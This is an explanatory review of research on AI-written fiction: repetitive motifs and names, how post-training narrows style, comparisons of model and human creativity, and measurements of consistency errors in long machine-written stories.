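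The words become more common in the training stories over the three stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, 3.0% of the stories contain one of the words. The share rises to 8.0% in preference training, where the model learns from pairs of answers in which one has been marked as better, and to 10.9% in reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill much of the remaining material, and so leaves harmless subjects like the lighthouse. They didn't test this, and nobody has retrained the model without those 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappears.

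Preference training can also exaggerate a mild preference. People tend to favour familiar text. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators lean towards answers to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In the standard mathematical account, ideal preference training takes the odds that judges prefer a kind of answer, raises them to a power that the developer sets, and multiplies the model's original odds of giving that answer by the result. Suppose a model writes familiar and strange endings equally often, and judges slightly prefer the familiar one, choosing it 55% of the time, or at odds of 1.22 to 1. With a power of 10, a common setting, the model's odds of writing the familiar ending become about 7.4 to 1, so it appears 88% of the time.

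Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, followed the narrowing through one model, OLMo 32B. They took copies of the model saved before post-training and after each stage of it, had each copy continue the openings of stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a free website, and compared the continuations with the originals. On the *New Yorker* stories, the copy saved before post-training varied in style about six times as much as the human writers did. After supervised fine-tuning the model varied slightly less than they did, and by the end of post-training about half as much. The share of sentences expressing conflict fell from 47% to 7.5%, compared with about 20% in the human text. Some of the narrowing was therefore an improvement, since the model had varied too much at first, but it continued well past the human level.

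Li and colleagues also had each copy continue the same opening five times. By the last two stages, the five continuations varied about 40% as much as they had before post-training. This partly addresses the objection that one author is being compared with many, because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself. The study used no readers, so it doesn't show whether people notice the difference.

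The stage of post-training that most reduces variety can differ between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of one model that went through the same three stages. One lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, the other in preference training. The paper also found that their stories, though closer in meaning, still made logically distinct claims. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

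OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides the clearest causal case, because the company could examine its own training. It traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward scored answers with creature words above those without them in 76.2% of the datasets checked. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The reward applied only to that personality, but mentions rose in nearly the same proportion without it.

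OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself, because developers reuse a model's answers as later training examples. Its engineers removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model picked up the habit although it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in its coding tool. The case concerns chat answers, but the overuse of lighthouses in stories could spread in the same way.

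### Remedies

Telling a model to be different only partly reduces repetition. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the stories written so far for a prompt, including other models' stories, and asked for one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but they still resembled other models' stories far more than human ones. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, made a noticeable difference only to the OLMo version that had not had preference training. Letting a model reason before writing made little consistent difference.

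Names are easier to fix. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* compared several methods:

- A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no reliable difference.
- A ban on each model's 20 commonest names cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but new favourites took over. Gemma, Google's open model, used Hemlock 44 times. Models also turned to invented names, and the share of English characters with a name in the US register fell from 52% to 20%.
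- The researchers' own method, speculative naming, cut the chance to 0.4%. The model writes the story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program keeps count of the names used so far and rejects any set with an overused one. The share of real English names stayed at 44%, and the method used about 3.3 times as much text as simply asking for a story.

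The blanks and the five proposals alone removed 89% of the repetition. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, does not reliably fix repetition. On the question sets in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did no better than asking for many answers at once.

Speculative naming changes only the names, and the researchers never tried it without the five pictured objects in the prompt. Without the objects, the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71%, and an instruction to avoid clichéd names barely made the stories less alike. In a small blind test, three readers favored speculative naming for natural names in 6 of 8 decided pairs, but favored the ordinary stories for creativity in 7 of 10. Either result could be due to chance. So far the method has made character names more varied, but there is no good evidence yet that it does the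 same for plots.

### What readers notice, and what some ask for

A judge who reads only one story can't tell that a character like Elias the lighthouse keeper recurs in others. Lighthouses appear in 51% of stories, so a judge who read two would find one in both about a quarter of the time, and might think it a coincidence. A judge who read ten would find lighthouses in at least three of them about 95% of the time. Few studies give a judge that many stories by the same model. The volunteers in *A Confederacy of Models* read 13 stories each, but only one per model. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared single AI excerpts with single human ones, so a model could in principle have won every comparison with the same image.

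Judges in preference training also miss repetition across prompts, because they compare two answers to one prompt. Rating stories one at a time can even reward this repetition. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

Some readers may not mind repetition. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied about 573,000 English conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share for research. About a third involved fiction, much of it fan fiction or erotica. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, the average user repeated or nearly repeated an earlier prompt 42% of the time. The figure was 69% for the most active 2% of users and 85% for the top ten users. One person began almost the same story, about a pregnant character from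 a video game, thousands of times. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't mark stories down for predictability in genres where it is part of the appeal.

That is a fair reply to a judge who expects literary surprise from every story, but it answers only part of the complaint. The people in these conversations chose to keep the premise and asked for another version, often in detail (the median opening prompt was 103 words). Someone who types "Tell me a story" and gets the lighthouse didn't choose the repetition, and a user who wants a new ending each time is worse off if the model keeps writing the same one.

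The conversations are also limited evidence about typical readers. The most active 2% of users account for more than 80% of the fiction, and counting only one conversation per user cuts fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%. No one asked these users why they kept going. Gupta and colleagues think many enjoyed the variations, but allow that some were still trying to get the story they wanted.

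## Is model fiction less creative than human fiction?

Researchers who score stories for creativity often start from cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of it as the ability to come up with new, surprising and valuable ideas. But judges see only the story, not the ability behind it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) point out that a model's story can be as creative as a person's if only the finished text counts, but not if creativity also depends on the process, the creator and the creator's surroundings.

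*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026) describes a Chinese writing competition that allowed AI, which an author named Yang won with a story made in three hours. Yang gave an AI system 66 prompts and cut the 40,000 characters it produced to 5,900. A judge could score the story for originality without knowing how it was made, and the score should be the same if Yang had written every word. All creativity scores for model fiction are judgements of the text in this way. They can show that readers find a story original, but not that the person or model that made it was imaginative.

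Researchers also have to turn Boden's terms into questions for judges. For *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024), a contest between a novelist and a model, three specialists designed a scoring guide. They merged newness and surprise into originality, and took value to mean attractiveness, or whether a text engages and satisfies its reader. They defined a work as original if it is the first to show some feature that other works then adopt. Nobody can apply that definition to a new story, so the judges instead answer whether its title, style and plot seem unusual. Their answers depend on what they have read before, so a judge who hasn't come across Elias the lighthouse keeper may find him quite original.

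The critics in the contest also gave each text an overall score for creativity, and these scores show roughly how they understood the word. Other things being equal, an extra point for original style went with about a third of a point more for creativity, and an extra point for attractive style went with less than a fifth of a point more.

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

In the 1960s the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance published tests with tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. Scorers rate the number of ideas (fluency), their variety (flexibility), their rarity (originality) and their detail (elaboration). In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the tests to finished stories, because people cannot observe a language model's thinking in a form they can interpret. They kept Torrance's four headings and asked experts what each should mean in fiction.

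The eight experts were three university teachers of creative writing, three MFA students, a young-adult novelist and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to suggest up to five measures per heading, then refined the list against a very short *New Yorker* story. They produced 126 suggestions, many of them near-duplicates. For instance, one expert wanted three-dimensional characters, and another asked whether the piece made a flat character complex. Three of the researchers sorted the suggestions separately, then merged their groups until they had 14. They chose the best-worded suggestion from each group, and GPT-4 turned it into a yes/no question where needed.

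Fluency in Torrance's test is a count of ideas, but here it covers pacing, endings and coherence, which are matters of craft more than invention. Five of the 14 questions are about fluency, so a competent but unoriginal story could still collect a fair number of passes.

The researchers then applied the test to 12 *New Yorker* stories, by authors including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, and 36 stories that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote from the same plots. They recruited ten new judges: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with MFAs. Three judges read each story, so each percentage below is out of 36 verdicts. The questions are paraphrased.

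| Heading | Question | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | Does the pacing feel right? | 94% | 61% | 53% | 8% |
| | Do scenes and summary balance? | 92% | 58% | 50% | 8% |
| | Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 89% | 14% | 36% | 6% |
| | Does the ending feel earned? | 92% | 33% | 19% | 8% |
| | Do the parts make a satisfying whole? | 92% | 56% | 33% | 22% |
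| Flexibility | Are varied viewpoints convincing, even unlikeable ones? | 72% | 19% | 17% | 8% |
| | Do inner life and outward action balance? | 92% | 36% | 19% | 17% |
| | Are the turns both surprising and fitting? | 89% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| Originality | Would an average reader get an original idea from it? | 75% | 11% | 19% | 0% |
| | Is it free of clichés? | 92% | 19% | 44% | 3% |
| | Is the form original? | 64% | 0% | 8% | 3% |
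| Elaboration | Is the world believable to the senses? | 94% | 58% | 42% | 17% |
| | Is each character developed enough? | 61% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| | Is there meaning below the surface? | 89% | 6% | 11% | 3% |
| All | Average | 85% | 30% | 28% | 9% |

GPT-4 and Claude came closest to the *New Yorker* stories on fluency, passing 38% and 44% of the fluency questions, compared with 92% for the *New Yorker* stories. On originality, GPT-4 passed 24% and Claude 10%, compared with 77%. GPT-4's lead over Claude on originality comes largely from the question about clichés. The widest gap was on subtext, where the *New Yorker* stories passed 89% of the time and no model passed more than 11%. When judges ranked the four stories that shared a plot, they put the *New Yorker* story first in 32 of 36 rankings and Claude's first in three of the other four.

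The judges' reasons help explain the results on clichés. One judge praised a *New Yorker* story for running a rabbi's monotonous drone together as "sonhisownflesh". A judge acknowledged that Claude's story avoided overused expressions but called its ideas hackneyed. Other criticisms were that GPT-4's characters were so defined by religion and culture that they became stereotypes, and that GPT-3.5 described reality hitting its heroine like a tidal wave. A story can therefore be clichéd in its phrasing, ideas or characters, and removing stock phrases fixes only the phrasing.

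Several judges said the models did not know how to finish a story. The endings shifted from the characters to their legacy and the wider community. Characters also said exactly what they meant, as when Max asks Sarah how they can "navigate this complexity without unraveling everything we've built". One judge thought this was a clumsy way to explain things to the reader and made no sense as something a person would say.

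The judges did not know who had written each story, but some learned to recognize the models. One noticed "inky darkness" and "tendrils" in story after story. A judge who had seen such repetition was partly reacting to earlier stories when answering a question about clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues also acknowledge that their experts leaned towards highbrow literary fiction. The questions may be unfair to a story told from one viewpoint, a play without a resolution, or a writer who works inventively within a traditional form such as myth. These objections could explain some of the gap between 85% and 30%, but hardly all of it.

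### A novelist against GPT-4

*Pron vs Prompt* compared GPT-4 Turbo with the novelist Patricio Pron, whom the literary magazine *Granta* named among the best young writers in Spanish in 2010. Each invented 30 film titles, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. Pron wrote in Spanish, while GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and another in English, for a total of 180 synopses. Six critics and literature scholars scored the synopses from 0 to 3 on each quality. Three read both writers in Spanish, and the other three, who were bilingual, read Pron in Spanish and GPT-4 in English.

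Pron scored higher than GPT-4 on every quality. He averaged 1.94 for creativity, about double GPT-4's score. For original style he scored 1.70, against 0.63 for GPT-4 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. Critics gave GPT-4 the top mark for creativity in 11 of 360 verdicts, but no two critics gave it to the same GPT-4 synopsis.

GPT-4's scores for original style were 57% higher when it worked from Pron's titles than from its own, and its synopses also seemed to have more of a voice. Pron's titles seem to have given the model ideas it had not come up with itself. Marco and colleagues conclude that its texts became significantly more creative, but their own test doesn't quite support that, because the increase in the creativity score could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Pron did slightly better with GPT-4's titles, which he disliked. He said he "tried to take them in completely different directions",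 and that seems to have helped him.

Some of the invention in a model's story may belong to whoever wrote the prompt, which complicates any score for the model's creativity. Marco and colleagues deliberately kept GPT-4's instructions simple, since improving them would have amounted to collaboration. This made the contest fair, but the results probably understate what a skilled user could have got from GPT-4.

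GPT-4 also trailed Pron by more in Spanish than in English. The difference was clear for style and voice but not for the originality or appeal of the theme, which suggests that its prose was weaker in Spanish but its ideas were about as good. The bilingual judges had an obvious clue to authorship, since every English text was GPT-4's, though on average they guessed the author no better. The contest also involved only one novelist and one kind of writing, the film synopsis. A synopsis tests the idea and the voice but leaves out most of what the Torrance judges complained about, such as dialogue and endings.

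### Twelve models against five students

Models did much better against less experienced writers. *A Confederacy of Models* compared stories by twelve models available in April 2023 with stories by five creative writing students. Each story had to narrate an epic single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*, in Toole's style. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams wanted a scene so odd that no model could have read one like it. The models' stories averaged 379 words. Student volunteers scored every story out of 10 on each of ten criteria, for a total out of 100. The paper lists only ten volunteers for writing and scoring combined, so some of the writers were probably also judges.

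GPT-4 scored highest with 80.2, followed by Claude 1.2 with 74.4 and the students with 70.1. The weakest model, Alpaca, scored 32.1. With ten total scores per writer, the difference between GPT-4 and the students could be due to chance. It is statistically significant only when the researchers treat all 100 individual marks as independent, which they are not, because the same reader gives several marks to one story.

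Originality was the only criterion on which the students beat every model. They averaged 8.0, against 7.6 for GPT-4, 7.1 for Claude and 7.0 for Microsoft's Bing Chat, but differences that small could be due to chance. The other nine models were clearly less original. On humor, the same three models scored between 6.0 and 6.5, close to the students' 6.4, and none of the others scored above 3.4. The students did worst on the epic manner, scoring 4.9 against GPT-4's 8.1.

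*Art or Artifice?* tested similar models in the same year and got a very different result. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams attribute the difference mainly to the *New Yorker* authors' skill and their freedom to choose a story, which the models did not have. The task may also matter. The prompt gives every writer a surprising premise, Reilly fighting a pterodactyl, and a few hundred words leave little room for subtext or for an ending that drags on.

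### How the stories are built

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models and longer texts, and described the stories instead of grading them. Gemini 2.5 Flash derived a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote one story per prompt. Including the human originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

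There were too many stories for people to read closely, so the researchers used models. GPT-5.1 outlined the characters, events, timeline and other elements of 600 of the stories. It then compared the outlines of stories that shared a prompt and proposed multiple-choice questions about how they differed. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story, producing nearly 19 million answers.

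Two people checked 240 answers, drawn from 12 stories, but no human judge rated the quality of any story. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with Gemini at 0.84 on average and with each other at 0.74. Gemini therefore seems to identify these features about as reliably as a person, though 240 answers is a small sample for 304 questions.

These are some of the largest differences. The models' figures are averages across all five.

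| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices settle the ending | 46% | 69% |
| The ending rests on inner acceptance or understanding | 27% | 47% |
| The story treats the main character's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion shows mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
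| The text mainly names emotions outright | 29% | 8% |
| The story refers to specific works by name | 47% | 24% |

Models tend to convey a character's fear with a tightening chest and cold sweat, where a human author might write that the character "felt afraid". Writing teachers often advise students to show an emotion instead of naming it, and models do this far more often than published authors. But models tend to state a story's theme outright. A story about a grieving character will typically end with the narrator explaining the lesson, which is the fault the Torrance judges described in 2023 and the paragraph editors in 2024.

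The models' single-track plots are harder to call a fault, since more than half of the human stories had no subplots either, and many admired short stories follow one line of events. Length may also play a part. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote about 3,000 words on average, less than half as much as the human authors, which leaves less room for a second plot. The paper reports that humans break the fourth wall 67% of the time and models 39%, but its own table gives 0.67 and 0.39 as averages on a scale, not percentages of stories.

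Russell and colleagues also trained a program to tell human stories from models' stories using only the answers to questions about narrative, not style. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that balances its success on each group. They then had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, needless explanation and similar faults, using the method from *Can AI writing be salvaged?*. The edits left the structure of the stories alone, and the program's score on this smaller set fell only slightly, from 95.5 to 93.9.

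Russell and colleagues measured originality by rarity, meaning how far a story's answers lie from those of the 25 most similar stories. The human story was the rarest of the six that shared a prompt in 58% of cases, compared with about 17% expected by chance. That overstates the difference, because five sixths of the stories in the comparison came from models, so a typical model story has many more potential neighbors than a human one. A fairer measure is how widely each group spreads around its own average, and human stories varied 22% more than the models' stories. Rarity also isn't creativity in Boden's sense, because a story with its scenes in random order would be rare but have no value to a reader.

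### Less creative than whom?

*The Reader is the Metric*, by Marco and colleagues, compares the earlier studies. Models lost to human writers when literary experts judged, roughly tied when writing students judged, and won when ordinary readers judged. One of those wins was over canonical poets, so the results follow the judges' expertise more closely than the human writers' skill.

Two newer studies compared models with less celebrated writers. Tutone and colleagues found that readers scored model stories and stories by forum amateurs almost equally for creativity, at 3.27 and 3.16 out of 5. Asano and Bastos's study had 58 readers, most of them trained or active in Japanese writing or literature. Each read the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional or amateur authors and ranked four endings per story: the author's own, one that ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one that it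 wrote from detailed instructions, and one that it and a human author wrote together.

Co-written endings ranked highest and endings generated from the opening alone ranked lowest, the only difference the researchers considered reliable. The human authors' own endings, those generated from detailed instructions and the co-written ones did not differ reliably in rank. Readers disagreed more about the human endings, which drew some of the best scores and some of the worst, while co-written endings rarely drew either. In discussion groups, some participants called the co-written endings polished but short on originality. Only seven people took part in those groups, so this evidence is tentative. The ranking data came from 2024, and one of the human authors was on the research team.

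If that pattern holds, an average is a poor summary of creativity. If half of a panel gives a story 5 and the other half gives it 1, while everyone gives a second story 3, both stories average 3, but only the first has readers who love it. An editor or prize jury looking for exceptional work would prefer the first story, while a company that wants few complaints would prefer the second. Reports that models have caught up with human writers nearly always rely on averages.

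Marco and colleagues, writing about the Pron contest, suggested that language models are inherently limited because they tend to produce probable text, while the best authors write improbable text that still carries meaning. They doubted that rival models of the time would do much better than GPT-4. The contest did not test this explanation, and some evidence casts doubt on a fixed limit. A better title made GPT-4's style more original, and further training on an author's books has produced imitations that impressed judges with MFA training. Mirowski and colleagues also think that models' apparent skill at creative writing is improving with new releases.

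No good test of this question yet exists for the models of late 2026. The Torrance results describe models from 2023, the model that competed against Pron dates from early 2024, and human judges did not score the newer models' stories in *StoryScope*. That paper's findings about theme and plot are the best available guide to what newer models do by default, but they come from prompts that asked for a story, not from a writer's repeated attempts to get a better one.

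Evidence from the last few weeks shows only that model writing is still recognizable. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models can identify AI prose and even AI ideas about as well as specialized detectors. But being recognizable doesn't make a writer uncreative. The same paper found that a leading model could name the author of 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well. Human juries may find it harder to tell AI fiction from human fiction. A story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations in May 2026 that its author had used AI.

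## Where do long stories contradict themselves?

A story contradicts itself when something in it cannot be true alongside what came before. Researchers call this a consistency error or, when it affects the plot, a plot hole. Judges have mostly read short texts, in which a writer has little to forget. The table illustrates five common kinds of error with an invented novel about Ada, who runs a ferry to a haunted island.

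| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | Dates or durations don't add up | The crossing takes two days, but Ada leaves on Monday morning and lands in time for Monday's supper |
| Character facts | Someone's past, knowledge or abilities change for no reason | Ada can't swim in chapter 1 and swims out to a buoy in chapter 6 |
| World rules | The setting breaks its own laws | Ghosts can't touch iron, until one opens an iron gate |
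| Cause and effect | An event has no cause, or one that couldn't produce it | The engine is beyond repair, and the next day it starts |
| Abandoned thread | The story drops something it made important | A stranger gives Ada a locked box in chapter 2, and nobody mentions it again |

Human authors make these mistakes too. Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in the leg in another. Some apparent contradictions are deliberate. Ada, for example, might have lied about not being able to swim.

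Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal definition. They treat a story as a set F of statements that are true in its world. A statement φ is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false:

F without φ ⇒ not φ

If Ada can't swim and never learns, then "Ada swam to the buoy" is false. Reaching that conclusion also takes some knowledge of the world, such as that people don't learn to swim overnight, so the fuller version of the definition includes the reader's beliefs about the world. The definition also applies in reverse, since swimming to the buoy implies that Ada can swim, so it shows that two sentences conflict but not which one to change. It doesn't cover abandoned threads, because nothing in the novel contradicts the locked box. A reader has to finish the novel to be sure that the author forgot the box.

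### Why length makes consistency harder

Each new passage has to agree with everything before it. A story of n passages has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of passages that could conflict. At 250 words a passage, a 2,000-word story has 28 pairs and a 50,000-word novel has 19,900. The novel is 25 times as long but has about 700 times as many pairs. The passages in most pairs are unrelated, so the risk of contradiction grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

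Writing in one pass adds to the difficulty. Elkins (2026) points out in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that a model working this way doesn't go back to earlier pages when a later development changes what they mean. A novelist who decides in chapter 6 that Ada must swim can return to chapter 1 and give her lessons, but a model can do this only if someone adds an editing step.

Developers often get book-length text by asking for one segment at a time. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models an outline, the previous segment and a running summary. If none of these mentions that Ada can't swim, the model has no access to that fact. Summaries do omit such facts. In one fairy tale that Sclar and colleagues used, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary omitted the waking, so the dragon goes straight from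 sleep to the chase.

A writer also has to track what each character believes. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which presents a memory system for writing long fiction, Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is out. A model that records only where the key is may write that Leo goes straight to the book.

### Counting errors in thousands of stories

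The largest count of these errors comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*. They had OpenAI's o4-mini turn stories from seven public collections into 2,000 prompts, each asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words. The model being tested writes freely from a brief set-up in 751 prompts, continues an opening in 432, expands an outline in 422, and fills the gap between a given beginning and ending in 395. One prompt asks for the story of a pizza manager in rural Alaska who runs into a bull moose on a late delivery.

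The researchers drew on narrative theory and earlier studies to define 19 types of error in five categories. Errors in timeline and plot logic include faulty cause and effect and abandoned plot threads. Characterization errors involve characters' memory, knowledge and skills, while world-building errors involve rules, social norms and geography. Errors in factual detail involve appearance, names and numbers. The last category, narrative and style, covers shifts in viewpoint, tone and style, which can be faults without contradicting anything.

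An automatic checker built on o4-mini searched each story for passages that might conflict and compared them in pairs. For every contradiction, it quoted both passages and recorded its reasoning. Li and colleagues then calculated the number of contradictions per 10,000 words in each story and averaged the results.

| Model or system | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
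| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| DOME, a multi-step writing system | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

By this count, GPT-5 made about one error in every eleven stories. GPT-4o made as few per story, but only because its stories were about a seventh as long, far shorter than the prompts asked for. A single error also counts heavily in a very short story, which partly explains MiniMax's figure. Most models made the most errors in factual details and timelines, and made more errors in free writing than in tasks that supplied more of the story. The newest models in the test date from 2025.

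Errors per story rose roughly linearly with length in the two models that Li and colleagues plotted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. If every pair of passages were equally likely to clash, the curve would bend upwards. Perhaps most facts matter only for a few pages after they appear. The checker may also miss more clashes when passages are far apart, which would flatten the curve.

### Where in the story the errors fall

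For six of the seven error types whose positions the paper lists, the original fact appeared on average 20 to 24% of the way through the story, and the contradiction 34 to 49% of the way through. The gap was longest for contradictions of geography and dates, at about 30% of the story, or roughly 2,700 words in a 9,000-word one. For confusions of viewpoint it was under 5%, so a reader could catch one without remembering much.

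These positions are surprisingly early. If a fact appears 20% of the way in and the contradiction is equally likely to come anywhere after that, it should come on average at 60%. Either models tend to contradict themselves early, or o4-mini detects contradictions better near the opening of a story. The positions are also approximate. For geographical errors, the average positions of the fact and the contradiction are 19 points apart, but the average gap between the two passages is 31 points. These figures can differ only if o4-mini sometimes treated the later passage as the established fact.

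Readers, by contrast, have complained about endings. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, compared fiction by people and models in English and Chinese, at lengths of 3,000 to 20,000 words or characters. Their human judges saw a "high-starting, low-ending" pattern in the models' work. Both results could hold, because a weak ending need not contradict anything. But counting contradictions will not show where a story starts to disappoint.

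Li and colleagues also measured the entropy of two small Qwen models' predictions for each word, which is high when a model spreads its probabilities over many candidate words. Entropy was 12% higher in the faulty passages than in the text as a whole for one model and 19% higher for the other, and the researchers suggest using such rises as an early warning. However, the details a story can contradict include names, dates and numbers, which are probably hard to predict even when they are right. Comparing the faulty passages with correct names and dates would be a better test than comparing them with the whole text.

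### How people checked the counts

Li and colleagues tested their checker on 200 stories that a Qwen model wrote with five deliberate errors in each. The checker found 550 of the 1,000 errors, and 88% of the passages it flagged were planted errors. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found 171 errors according to the paper's text, but an average of 138.5 according to its results table.

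The researchers conclude that the checker is more reliable than people, but this comparison doesn't support that because it measured how many errors people catch while skimming. The novelists were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If the stories averaged even 3,000 words, that would mean about 20 hours of reading a day at a normal pace.

Sclar and colleagues split short tales into three acts and had a model pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the whole tale with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts to produce a tale that contradicted itself. At least three people checked each result, and 70% passed. The final set had 207 flawed tales and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

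Nine undergraduates studying English then judged 50 of the tales, with three answers for each. They were right 76% of the time about whether a tale had an error, where guessing would score 50%. They mostly erred by overlooking details. Models more often reported errors that weren't there, for instance by treating a character's bluff or a fairy tale's magic as a contradiction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on these tales, but its accuracy fell to 56% on tales averaging 2,700 words. The students didn't judge the longer tales, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's accuracy falls as fast.

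False alarms matter most when real errors are rare, as in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*. The study used GPT-5 to write 36 stories from 12 *Lost in Stories* prompts, with three different ways of keeping track of the plot. Two assessors with backgrounds in narrative analysis read each complete story without knowing which method had produced it, and marked which of the 19 error types it contained. A coordinator settled disagreements and confirmed only five errors across all the stories. An automatic judge, this time DeepSeek V4 Pro, flagged eight errors, including four of the five confirmed ones.

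Even careful readers often marked different errors. The two assessors agreed on seven errors, and only one of them marked each of 11 others. The coordinator's final list has five errors, fewer than the seven they agreed on, which is odd if the coordinator was only settling disagreements.

For two of the three methods, people confirmed one error in 12 stories, or 0.08 per story, close to the 0.09 that Li and colleagues report for GPT-5. That makes the low figure for GPT-5 believable, though one error is very little evidence. The ranking of the other strong models is less certain, because a modest rate of false alarms could explain much of the difference between them.

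Some of the sample detections in *Lost in Stories* look like false alarms. In one, a narrator says he has hitchhiked "since I was twenty-one, a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has done it for about six years. The checker interpreted the first remark as ten years of hitchhiking, but he could have started in 1990 and be speaking in 1996. In another, an opera house is a ruin in one passage and full of life in a second, but the second begins "It happened on a night when" and reads like a memory of an earlier time.

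Sclar and colleagues had models retell 207 tales in a modern setting, then ran their best detector on the originals and the retellings. It flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the retellings, depending on the model. In one kind of error, a horse talks in a modern setting and no one is surprised. The researchers count this as an error, though a writer of magical realism might not.

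### What sampled passages can show

Shetty and colleagues generated fiction and non-fiction books, averaging 49,000 words, to test whether software can tell which model wrote a text. They used human judges mainly to confirm that the books were reasonable. Ten university volunteers judged ten books, one per model. They rated five randomly chosen passages from each book on five qualities, then answered five questions about the book as a whole.

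On a scale of 1 to 5, coherence averaged 4.3 for the passages and 3.8 for whole books. The whole-book score was lower for all ten models, including GPT-5.1, which fell from 5.0 to 4.0. Engagement hardly changed (3.6 and 3.5), so the volunteers weren't simply harsher in the second round. The drop is consistent with books that read well page by page but hold together less well overall. The evidence is weak, though, because few people rated each book and their ratings agreed poorly. It's also unclear from the paper whether they read the pages between the passages.

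A judge can spot a contradiction within a single page from one sampled passage, but can catch one that spans the book only if both halves are in the sample. If the five passages were 500 words each, they would cover about 5% of a 49,000-word book, and the chance that they include both halves of a given contradiction would be about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Even with 20 such contradictions in the book, a judge would have only about a 5% chance of seeing both halves of any of them. For an even chance of catching one particular contradiction, the judge would have to read 71% of the book. Abandoned threads are harder to catch, because the judge has to read everything after the locked box to know that it never comes back.

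### Twenty pages and a hundred

In *From Personas to Plot*, Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of writing 20-page (10,000 to 15,000 words) and 100-page (50,000 to 60,000 words) stories, with five stories at each length. In their own system, Magnet, a separate model proposes each character's next action, another criticizes it, and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the prose. Magnet keeps a shared record of facts, such as whether the character Lucia is still holding back evidence, and updates it as the story progresses.

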